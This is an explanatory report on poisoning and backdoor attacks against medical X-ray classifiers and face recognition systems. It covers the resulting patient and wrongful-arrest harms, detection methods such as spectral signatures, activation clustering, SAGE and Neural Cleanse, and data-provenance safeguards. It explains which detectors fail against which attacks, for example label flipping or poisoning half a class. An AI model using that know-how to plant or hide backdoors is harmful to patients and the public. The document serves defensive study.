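A simple queue shows what a wrong low priority costs. Suppose X-rays arrive at random, a radiologist spends an average of three minutes on each, and reading fills 90% of the working time. If the software marks 20% as urgent, those wait about 3.3 minutes on average and the rest about 33 minutes. In standard queueing theory, the ratio between the two waits is

1 / (1 − ρ)

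where ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy. At 90%, a patient whom the software wrongly leaves out of the urgent group waits ten times as long. In a busier department the ratio is higher.

A patient whose X-ray is given the wrong priority waits 33 minutes on average, only six minutes longer than if the hospital had no software and the radiologist read the X-rays in order of arrival. The danger is greater if the hospital relies on the software to find emergencies and leaves "routine" X-rays until the next day.

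The radiologist may also search less carefully through images that the software has marked as low risk. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer among the images they see. He was discussing breast screening, where about 0.4% of women have cancer. A poisoned worklist tool could therefore delay the reading of a sick patient's scan and make the radiologist less likely to find the disease.

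An attack that causes false alarms would delay other patients. If the share marked as urgent rose from 20% to 50% in the same queue, truly urgent patients would wait about 4.9 minutes instead of 3.3. The extra wait matters little when each X-ray takes three minutes to read, but the same 49% increase could matter for scans that take much longer.

### X-rays that no doctor reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It is unclear how many hospitals now work this way. If the software wrongly reports X-rays as normal, no radiologist checks them, so r is zero in the calculation above and the hospital misses all 200 patients.

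This use can still be safer than the calculation suggests if the software reports only X-rays with very low scores, say below 0.05, and sends the rest to a radiologist. An attacker would then have to flip more than 95% of the group's pneumonia labels to bring the best score for an unmistakable pneumonia below the limit, compared with just over half for a threshold of 0.5. Faint cases start with lower scores and would need fewer flips. A strong enough backdoor could push even an obvious case below the limit.

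Research on unpoisoned models shows why hospitals are interested in them. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI models with the doctors who first read chest X-rays in a health screening programme. All three models detected suspected lung cancer at higher rates than the doctors, but they also produced 0.065 to 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the doctors. Over 10,000 examinations, that is 650 to 1,470 false positives instead of about 20, so someone would have to review many more healthy people's X-rays.

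A high negative predictive value is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a screening model, because it can hide missed disease. This value is the share of patients classified as low risk who do not have the disease. In a University of California, Los Angeles, study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI could classify 58.2% of ordinary mammograms and 68.1% of three-dimensional ones as low risk. The negative predictive value for the three-dimensional images was 99.8%. But if 0.4% of women have cancer, a program that calls every woman healthy reaches 99.6% while missing every cancer.

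### Harm from missed disease and from false alarms

A patient with missed pneumonia may go home without antibiotics and return with sepsis. A missed lung cancer can grow until surgery is no longer possible, and a patient with missed tuberculosis can infect other people. A false normal report may also give the next doctor less reason to order another X-ray.

False alarms lead to unnecessary CT scans, antibiotics and sometimes biopsies, which can cause radiation exposure, side effects and worry. An attacker could cause false alarms by relabelling healthy patients as sick. If the false alarm rate among the 9,500 healthy patients in the example rose from 10% to 30%, false alarms would rise from 950 to 2,850. With 425 true detections, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 31% to 13%, and doctors might begin to ignore the real ones too.

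AI alerts influence what doctors order. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency doctors ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle collapsed lungs they had first missed, after the AI alerted them. Every alert was correct, so the study doesn't show how often doctors would order a scan after a false one. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial tools that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case but increased false positives.

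Staff see false alarms as they happen and can complain about them, but a missed disease looks like a normal result. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would therefore have good reason to make the model miss disease.

### Three ways face recognition can fail people

A face recognition system can let the wrong person in, fail to recognise someone it should find, or wrongly identify an innocent person. An attacker would need a different method for each of these errors, and could often cause them without changing the training data.

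| Failure | Poisoning that could cause it | A way without poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| False admission at a border, bank or hospital drug store | A backdoor in the feature extractor, with an accomplice who enrols wearing the trigger; or a backdoor in the liveness check | A morph in a passport, or a pattern worn at enrolment |
| Failure to recognise a wanted person | A backdoor in the extractor or detector, with the wanted person wearing the trigger | An altered reference photograph, or a covered face |
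| Wrong suspect | Changed identity labels that make the extractor worse at telling similar people apart | A photograph filed under the wrong name in a police database |

A poisoned facial recognition system could admit the wrong person. With a backdoor in the extractor, someone whom border officers would stop could travel under an accomplice's identity. Poisoning a bank's liveness check makes a real customer a more likely victim, because a printed photograph of the customer may then be enough to open the account. In a hospital drug store, a thief could use a nurse's photograph in the same way to take opioids. The door log would record the nurse's name, and the hospital might then investigate the nurse.

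A backdoor that pulls triggered faces together could also stop a system from recognising a wanted person, because it should pull each triggered face away from its owner's ordinary photographs. Suppose the extractor places every triggered face within 20° of the attacker's chosen direction, and the wanted person's stored embedding lies at 90° to that direction. The person's triggered face is then at least 70° from the stored embedding, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.34, below a match threshold of 0.5. This remains a prediction from geometry, because the experiments with poisoned extractors mostly measured matches between triggered faces.

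**Wrong suspect.** It would be hard to make a poisoned extractor accuse one chosen person, since the "master face" attacks mostly failed and flipped labels can link two people only if both are in the training set. An attacker might instead mix up the identity labels of many people from one group, so that the extractor separates that group badly. In a search of N photographs of other people with a false match rate f, the expected number of false matches is

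N × f

A search of a million photographs with a false match rate of one in a million produces one false match on average. If poisoning raised the rate tenfold, the same search would produce ten. This scenario is hypothetical, and the increase could look like the differences in accuracy between demographic groups that researchers have already found in unpoisoned systems.

### Arrests after ordinary false matches

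The harm from a false match is clearest in police work. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a list published in April 2026 by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), names 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. The ACLU represents some of those arrested. Ordinary recognition errors and weak police checks led to these arrests, and there is no sign that anyone had poisoned the systems.

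Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with her name. Detectives compared the photographs by eye but did not check where she had been. She lost her job. In December, after prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home.

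A human check often fails because the software has already chosen someone who looks like the suspect. Police may put that person's photograph in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect, and the witness then picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases police overlooked obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the picture, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect.

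Counts of these cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026 and calls such errors "as much human as machine". Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth person, although he is already among the 14. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The true number of cases is probably higher, because police don't always disclose that they used face recognition. Yu and Wessler write that police concealed its use in Kimberlee Williams's case from the court that issued the warrant.

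More cases came to light later in 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts one man's financial loss at $45,000. In Kentucky, police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead in November and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing.

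A poisoned system could produce the same kind of false lead. The checks that would have protected Williams and Osorio, such as asking where they were at the time, work whatever caused the false match, but police who skipped them would be unlikely to catch the error.

### Patients identified by their faces

Hospitals can also use face recognition to find a patient's record at registration, or to identify someone who arrives unconscious. A false match could show the doctor another patient's allergies, medicines or blood type. A failure to match usually does less harm, because staff can ask for a name or open a new record, but doctors treating an unconscious patient may not learn about an allergy.

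The risk depends heavily on how the hospital searches its database. In a hypothetical hospital with 200,000 enrolled patients and a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search of the whole database gives two false matches on average. If staff first enter the date of birth, about seven records remain, and the chance of a false match falls to roughly one in 15,000. Entering the date of birth also makes a backdoor harder to exploit, because a person wearing the trigger would have to give the accomplice's date of birth. That wouldn't stop two people who had agreed to share one identity, for example to use the same insurance.

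A wrong match can also create bad training data. If a hospital files one patient's X-ray under another patient's name, software may later pair the image with the wrong diagnosis. Many such errors could damage the next diagnostic model even if nobody tampered with its labels directly.

### How long an attack could go unnoticed

In expert estimates by Abtahi and colleagues, poisoning would go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months in the pneumonia model that misses disease in one demographic group, 6 to 24 months in models that pass standard tests, and more than a year in a poisoned model shared through federated learning.

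The example of 10,000 X-rays can help check whether these estimates are plausible. Suppose the hospital takes that many in a year and confirms some patients' diagnoses independently, for instance with a CT scan. Among 30 confirmed cases of disease, the software would miss nine or more about 3% of the time if its false negative rate were still 15%, and about 91% of the time if the rate had risen to 40%. Thirty confirmed cases are therefore enough for a fairly reliable warning.

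The targeted group has 500 cases a year, so a hospital that confirmed all of them would have 30 confirmed cases in about three weeks. A hospital that confirmed 12% would need six months, and one that confirmed 6% would need a year. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is therefore reasonable only for a hospital that confirms few diagnoses. It also assumes that someone looks at the targeted group separately. Otherwise, the attack could go unnoticed for years.

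Using the software every day won't necessarily help doctors notice a problem sooner. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warned in an editorial that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results may overlook a change in performance after a software update. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes her advice that each institution should regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

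In face recognition, how quickly a false match is discovered depends on whom it harms. An innocent suspect will protest, and a bank customer may notice missing money. But if a traveller crosses a border under an accomplice's identity, both people want the false match to go unnoticed, and the system records an ordinary crossing.

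## Finding poisoned images in a training set or traces of them in a model

Developers can search the training set for suspicious images or examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor before anyone relies on it. In laboratory tests, the same method has found nearly every poisoned image in one experiment and none in another. The methods also differ in what the developer must already have to use them.

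| Method | What it looks for | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Images far from the average of their class, in the direction in which the class varies most | The training images, the trained model and a guess at the number of poisoned images |
| Activation clustering | A small, separate cluster within a class | The training images and the trained model |
| Cleaning from verified examples | Images that resemble known poisoned ones | A few images confirmed as clean and a few confirmed as poisoned |
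| Trigger reconstruction | A small pattern that changes many images to one label | The finished model and some correctly labelled images |
| Explanation maps | A spot that decides the answer but has nothing to do with the disease or face | The finished model and an image that carries the trigger |
| Early Identity Pruning | A person whom a face model learns unusually fast | Control of the training |
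| Comparison with a trusted model | Faces on which two models disagree | A second model known to be clean |
| Vision-language detector | Visible signs of tampering | Access to several general AI models |

### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A trigger that is barely noticeable among the pixels can stand out clearly in a late layer, because the network has learned to respond to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned images. They train a network on the suspect data, then do the following for each class:

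1. Record the activations aᵢ of every image i in a late layer.
2. Subtract the class average ā from each.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector.
4. Give each image the score [(aᵢ − ā) · v]².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores.

They then train a new network on the remaining images.

Suppose the attacker has poisoned a share ε of a class, and the average activations of the poisoned and clean images differ by Δ. This difference adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If that is large compared with the ordinary variation within the class, v points roughly along Δ. After centring, the average clean image lies ε‖Δ‖ from zero and the average poisoned image lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from zero. With ε = 0.1, the average poisoned image is nine times as far from zero as the average clean image, and the part of its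 score that comes from Δ is 81 times as high.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if ε is below one half and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. For the proof to apply, the gap must be at least about 8σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. The method can also work with smaller gaps.

The experiments added 250 or 500 triggered images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The method usually left fewer than ten of them in the training set, and after retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on an unpoisoned model. The method works best on backdoors that the network has learned well. When the trigger had worked at least 99% of the time, at most four poisoned images remained. The worst result, with 57 of 250 left, came from an attack that had succeeded only 74% of the time.

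The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images from every class. With a maximum of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because each class has thousands of similar pictures.

A clean-label attack can leave almost no gap between poisoned and clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack and tests spectral signatures against it, giving the detector the advantage of knowing the poisoned class. The detector selected 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. A random selection would have included about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the detector found none.

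### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also starts from the activations of each class. A model may classify both a pneumonia X-ray with a trigger and a healthy X-ray as "normal", but for different reasons, so their activations in the last hidden layer should differ. The method compresses each image's activations to about ten numbers, then uses the k-means algorithm to divide the class into two clusters.

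*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned. The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a cluster is suspicious. The simplest rule is to suspect a cluster much smaller than the other. Another is to measure how well separated the clusters are.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues got their best results by training a new model without the suspect cluster and using it to classify the removed images. They divide the number classified under their training label by the number classified under the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poisoning. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.5. This check requires an extra round of training. It would probably miss a clean-label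 attack, because the removed images would have correct training labels and the new model would assign them the same ones.

The size rule takes less computation but is less reliable. Two of the ten clean classes in the same experiments split 70 to 30, so a rule that suspects any cluster below 35% would have falsely flagged both. Separation can also mislead. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many sets of only clean images scored as more suspicious than sets that included images with a working trigger. Its triggers exploited weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned.

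### Near-perfect on small X-rays, useless on CIFAR-10

Tamang ran both detectors on PneumoniaMNIST, the set of very small chest X-rays, and on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rates were 0, 1, 5 and 10%, with five training runs at each. The attack put a bright square on images from other classes and moved them into one target class. The clustering detector could flag a cluster only if it made up at most 35% of its class.

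If the target class makes up a share q of the data and the attacker moves a further share p of the data into it, poisoned images make up p/(p + q) of the enlarged class. The table gives this fraction and the results.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | Spectral AUC | Highest possible spectral AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
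| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The last column follows from how Tamang scored the spectral detector. He replaced each image's score with its rank within its class, so every clean class also has images near the top. Even a detector that ranks all poisoned images above the clean ones in their class can't reach an AUC of 1. On the X-rays, the measured AUCs almost equal the maximum possible with this scoring, so the apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes mostly from the scoring.

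With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, p and q are both 0.1, so poisoned images make up half of the target class. This exceeds the 35% limit, and the clustering detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. The two clusters may still have separated poisoned images from clean ones, but the limit would have prevented a flag. The trigger worked on 97.2% of test images.

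Tamang calls the spectral detector's failure unexplained, but the centring step is a likely cause. When ε is one half, centring puts the average clean image and the average poisoned image equally far from zero on opposite sides, and squaring removes the sign. Both groups then get similar scores, however well the network separates them. The proof by Tran and colleagues also covers only ε below one half.

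Counting the images in each class could expose such an attack, because the target class had doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 images. A poisoned cluster exceeds the 35% limit only if the attacker enlarges the class by more than about 54%. A developer who knows roughly how many "no finding" X-rays to expect would notice such an increase. The expected number may be less clear in a collection pooled from many hospitals.

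Tamang also tried averaging the two detectors, which gave an AUC of at least 0.996 on the poisoned X-ray sets. But clustering alone already found almost everything there, and on CIFAR-10 at 10% both detectors and their average failed. In the one run he describes that required both detectors to agree, the share of poisoned X-rays found fell from 100% to 61.7%. The agreement rule could flag only the top tenth of each class by spectral rank, which was 145 images in the target class, where 235 were poisoned.

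The X-ray results come from an easy case. The images measure 28 × 28 pixels and the trigger is a 3 × 3 square at full brightness. Scaled up to an X-ray 2,400 pixels wide, the square would be about 257 pixels across, and anyone who opened the image would see it. Tamang did not test faint triggers spread over the whole image, such as FIBA's.

### When a rare disease looks like poison

On clean PneumoniaMNIST data, the clustering detector raised no false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, about 3% of the set each time. Tamang could not explain why otherwise identical runs differed. In a collection of 200,000 X-rays, a 3% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 6,000 images, which would take a radiologist 100 hours to check at one minute each.

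Deleting suspect images without checking them takes less work, but it may remove images of the patients the model most needs to learn from. The term ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² is the same whether the unusual share ε consists of poisoned images or images of patients with a rare disease. If a class of 5,000 X-rays includes 100 from patients with an uncommon infection, a rule that removes the 750 most unusual images could delete all 100. A model trained on the remaining images would then probably miss that infection, which is the kind of harm an attacker might have wanted.

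The original experiments tested varied classes but not rare cases. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", and the detector still found nearly all the poisoned images. But cats and dogs each made up half of that class, so neither was rare. In the reviews NeurIPS published of the paper (2018), one reviewer remained concerned that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

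A developer can limit the damage by having experts review flagged images before removing any and by counting how many would be lost from each age group, hospital and diagnosis. Children in a mostly adult collection are an obvious group to watch.

### Why flipped labels are harder to find

Label flipping without a trigger is harder for these detectors to find. Triggered images share a pattern that the network learns to recognise, so their activations tend to lie close together. A pneumonia X-ray relabelled "no finding" contains only ordinary signs of pneumonia. If the attack succeeds, the network learns to treat those signs as healthy in the targeted group, and the activations of the relabelled images move towards those of healthy patients. The gap Δ therefore shrinks as the attack becomes more effective.

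Comparing each image with its neighbours has a similar problem. A method called deep k-NN flags an image whose label differs from the most common label among the images with the most similar activations. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, note that it has no advantage when an attacker has manipulated the labels. If an attacker has flipped a quarter of a group's pneumonia labels, most of a relabelled image's neighbours still have the correct label and the method can flag it, but if the attacker has flipped three-quarters, most neighbours from that group share the wrong label. At least where the network separates the groups well, the check may therefore work against weak attacks but fail against those that flip more than half of a group's labels, which do the most harm.

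Accidental labeling errors make poisoned images even harder to find. In a collection with as many wrong labels as ChestX-ray14, a detector would flag thousands of accidental errors along with any deliberately flipped labels. The most direct check is still to compare the labels with a second, independent set.

### Cleaning from a few verified images

Some methods need examples that an expert has already checked. Han and colleagues use 22 verified images for CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate set of photographs turns every image into a list of numbers. For each unchecked training image, the method computes its cosine similarity sⱼ to each verified image j and estimates the probability of poisoning as

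(sum of exp(τsⱼ) over the verified poisoned images) / (sum of exp(τsⱼ) over all verified images)

A larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The method removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With 20 clean and two poisoned examples, each poisoned example must on average get at least ten times the weight of a clean one, so to be removed, an image has to resemble the known poison much more closely than it resembles the clean images.

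The researchers first tested three clean-label attacks that use no trigger and aim at one chosen test image. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images. The method found more than 480 of them on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35 to 51% were clean. When the clean examples it used did not cover the classes evenly, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

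It worked less well against four clean-label backdoors, which also poisoned 500 images each. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after cleaning and retraining. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for unusual activations in all the hidden layers.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
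| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE's figures look best, but it removed so much of the training data that accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 46 and 55%. SAGE kept that accuracy above 92%. Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor but barely affected the other three.

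In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. They found that how well a defence worked varied substantially with the test set-up. A hospital or bank therefore can't rely on a published detection rate unless the test resembled its own data and model.

The main practical difficulty with SAGE is finding the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues suggest that an investigation after an incident could uncover them. Ordinary inspection is unlikely to find them. They cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. Relying on a large set of supposedly clean images is therefore also risky. In the same study, five older defences that need such a set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned.

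These experiments did not test SAGE on X-rays or faces, and its network learned from everyday photographs. A medical version would probably need a network trained on a separate, trusted collection of X-rays.

### Examining the finished model

A hospital that buys a model may never see its training images. In federated learning, the central server doesn't have access to them either, which is one reason for using robust aggregation during training. Without the images, a defender can only look for traces of poisoning in the model itself.

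*Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a way to reconstruct a trigger from a finished model. For each label, a program searches for a pattern that makes the model give that label to images from other classes. It minimises

(average loss for the chosen label) + λ × (size of the pattern)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Without a backdoor, it usually takes a large pattern to change many different images to the same label. If the attacker has built in a shortcut, a small one is enough. A label whose pattern is far smaller than the others is therefore suspicious. According to Bolun Wang's slides on the method, the developer needs computing power and a set of correctly labelled images, but no poisoned ones. The developer can also use the reconstructed pattern to reject inputs that contain the trigger or to repair the model.

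Comparing pattern sizes between labels works poorly for a model that outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Two sizes are always equally far from their median, so a test for outliers can't single out either one. Face extractors are trained with too many labels to search quickly. MS1MV2 contains 85,000 people, so the search would take 59 days at one minute per person. After training, the extractor no longer has identity labels to search, only embeddings.

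*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) adds that the method assumes a trigger confined to a small, consistent region. A pattern spread over the whole image breaks that assumption. Unpoisoned models can also have weaknesses that a small pattern exploits, so finding such a pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Explanation maps take a different approach and show which parts of an image led to the model's answer. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses the grids of responses Aₖ in a late layer of the network. It weights each grid by wₖ, a measure of how strongly the answer depends on it, and adds them up:

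map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

If a bright square in the corner made the model call an X-ray normal, a map of the image regions that influenced the model should highlight the corner instead of the lungs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, used such maps to compare clean and backdoored networks and found that a backdoor strongly biases the network's internal responses. Maps could also expose the small trigger in Nwadike and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

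A diffuse trigger has no single spot for the map to highlight, so the map may show a broad patch over the chest, much like the map of a real pneumonia that affects both lungs. The developer also needs an image that contains the trigger, since a map of a clean X-ray shows only how the model handles clean X-rays. Even a highlighted corner can have a cause other than poisoning, such as a marker that one hospital's technologists place on X-rays of sicker patients.

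### Detectors for face recognition

Because attackers often put all the triggered faces under one name, a developer can look for a name that the extractor learns suspiciously fast. Le Roux and colleagues turned this into a defence called Early Identity Pruning. While an extractor trains from scratch, a program records how often it recognises each person in the training set. After the first 500 batches, and every 500 batches from then on, the program removes the person with the highest accuracy, until it has removed ten. (The printed algorithm selects the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

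With the team's usual batches of 1,024 images, the tenth removal comes after about 5.1 million images, which is less than one full pass through MS1MV2. In tests on five extractors, the program removed the poisoned identity early enough for the backdoor to disappear by batch 3,000. The other nine identities it removed were not poisoned, but losing them made little difference in so large a set, and the finished extractors performed as well as normally trained ones.

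The defence works only for a developer who trains the extractor, so a bank that buys a trained one can't use it. It also depends on the attacker using a single identity. Removing ten people would probably not stop a backdoor like those from the "master face" attacks, which spread triggered photographs across many names.

Le Roux and colleagues also recommend using large datasets with many people and limiting the number of photographs per person. In MS1MV2, a limit of 500 would keep any one person below 0.01% of the images, the poisoning rate at which the researchers' backdoor failed.

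A buyer can run a second, trusted extractor alongside the purchased one and look for disagreements. If the purchased extractor matches two faces and the trusted one places them far apart, the system can refuse the match. Unnervik and colleagues showed that this comparison can protect against a backdoor that makes one attacker match one victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against their own attack, in which anyone wearing the trigger matches an accomplice, but did not test it. Running two networks takes more computation, and the buyer has to be sure that the trusted one is clean.

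Their other results suggest that its success would depend on the trigger. An unpoisoned MobileFaceNet rarely matched different people who carried the small patch, so its results would usually differ from those of a poisoned extractor. But it matched most of those who carried the wave pattern, so both extractors would usually make the same mistake.

The detector by Wahida and colleagues asks five general AI models that can interpret pictures, all from 2025, whether a photograph contains anything suspicious, such as a sticker or unnatural make-up. If at least three say yes, it flags the photograph. The researchers tested 100 images from each of three datasets:

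| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 |

Voting helped a lot, because one of the models had wrongly flagged 48% of the clean PubFig photographs. But there were only 37 poisoned images, and a detector that misses 8% of poisoned images on average would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 37.

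False alarms would matter more in a real training set, where poisoned images are rare. If an attacker had poisoned 1,000 of a million photographs and the detector wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, there would be about 56,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the flagged photographs would be poisoned. Screening the whole set would require five million queries and sending every face to outside companies.

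Wahida and colleagues also report correcting 100% of the poisoned images by making small, calculated changes to them until a classifier trained only on clean data gave the right answer. A developer who already had such a classifier would have much less need to repair the poisoned set.

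## Tests, records and monitoring that would expose a poisoned model

Statistical detectors can expose an attack, and so can ordinary quality control, such as recording who changed the data, testing the model on correctly labelled images and following up real patients. Checks before training can keep poisoned data out of the model, but those after release can only limit the harm.

### Before training: hashes, signatures and limits on contributors

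A published list of hashes lets users detect replaced training images. The list should cover the labels too, because label flipping leaves the image hashes unchanged. An attacker who controls the download site could replace both an image and its hash, so the developer should also sign the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the list is genuine.

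Converting an image, for instance from DICOM to PNG, also changes its hash. If a record of each conversion contains the old hash, the script and the new hash, an auditor can run the script again on the original and check that the output has the new hash.

Hashes and signatures can't reveal tampering from before the first hash, so the developer should compute that hash as early as possible. Healthcare in Europe lists scanners, archives, workstations and report-writing software among the places where imaging data are at risk. A hash computed at the scanner would reveal tampering at all the later steps, which a hash computed when a researcher exports the image would miss.

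A log of label changes records the old label, the new one, who changed it, when and why. If an attacker changes the labels of 120 of a patient group's 200 pneumonia cases to "no finding", the log will contain 120 changes in the same direction for that group, probably from one account. Counting changes by account and group will reveal them. The log won't reveal labels that were wrong from the start, for example because someone altered the software that extracts labels from radiology reports. It also offers little protection if the people who edit labels can edit the log.

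Limiting each contributor's share works well against label flipping. If no hospital supplies more than 10% of a patient group's pneumonia cases, one dishonest hospital can flip at most 10% of the labels on those cases, which lowers the best score for a clear case of pneumonia only from about 1 to 0.9. The limit has to apply within each patient group because a hospital with 2% of all the images could still supply most of the images of children.

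The same limit does little against a backdoor, which may need only 1% of the images, as in Tamang's X-ray experiment. An attacker could also pose as many different contributors, as in the fake patient visits that Abtahi and colleagues imagine. A developer should therefore count verified people and institutions instead of accounts.

### Relabelling a random sample

In blind relabelling, an expert labels a random sample of training images again without seeing the existing labels or the model's answers. If the attacker has poisoned a fraction β of a large set, the chance that all n images in the sample are clean is (1 − β)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is therefore

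1 − (1 − β)^n

| Poisoning rate β | Chance that 300 images include a poisoned one | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

When the poisoning rate β is low, an expert would need to check about 3/β randomly chosen images for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image. Reading 30,000 X-rays at one minute each would take an expert 500 hours.

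Sampling each contributor separately doesn't necessarily reduce the number of images to check. In one example from Abtahi and colleagues, 50 institutions pool their data, and one of them poisons 250 of its 20,000 samples. If all the institutions contribute equally, 0.025% of the pooled images are poisoned, and a reviewer would have to draw nearly 12,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rate is 1.25% among the dishonest institution's own images, so 239 of those would be enough. But the reviewer doesn't know which institution is dishonest, and drawing 239 images from each of the 50 again comes to about 12,000.

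The formula gives only the chance of drawing a poisoned image, and a reviewer may still fail to recognise it. According to Abtahi and colleagues, even expert panels of radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5% of cases. If 1% of the labels are flipped, an expert who relabels 300 images might disagree with about 12 labels for ordinary reasons and three because of the attack. Three extra disagreements could easily be due to chance.

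Sampling the images where flipped labels would be concentrated helps more. Suppose the group with the 120 flipped labels has 1,000 X-rays in a collection of 20,000. The flipped labels make up only 0.6% of the collection but 13% of the group's "no finding" X-rays. A sample of 60 of the group's "no finding" X-rays would include about eight flipped labels and two or three ordinary disagreements, whereas a sample of 60 from the whole collection would contain no flipped labels about 70% of the time.

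Blind relabelling can also expose a backdoor that relies on changed labels, because a pneumonia X-ray with a small trigger still looks like pneumonia to a radiologist. It misses clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct.

### Before release: an independent test for each patient group

A test set reveals the effect of flipped labels only if its own labels are correct. The safest test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data, with labels from people who had no access to the training labels. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI on data independent of the data used to develop it and to assess its performance on vulnerable groups separately. The recommendations concern performance in general, but these tests would also expose many label-flipping attacks.

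The test needs enough sick patients from each group. To compare two false negative rates, p₁ and p₂, each of the two samples needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

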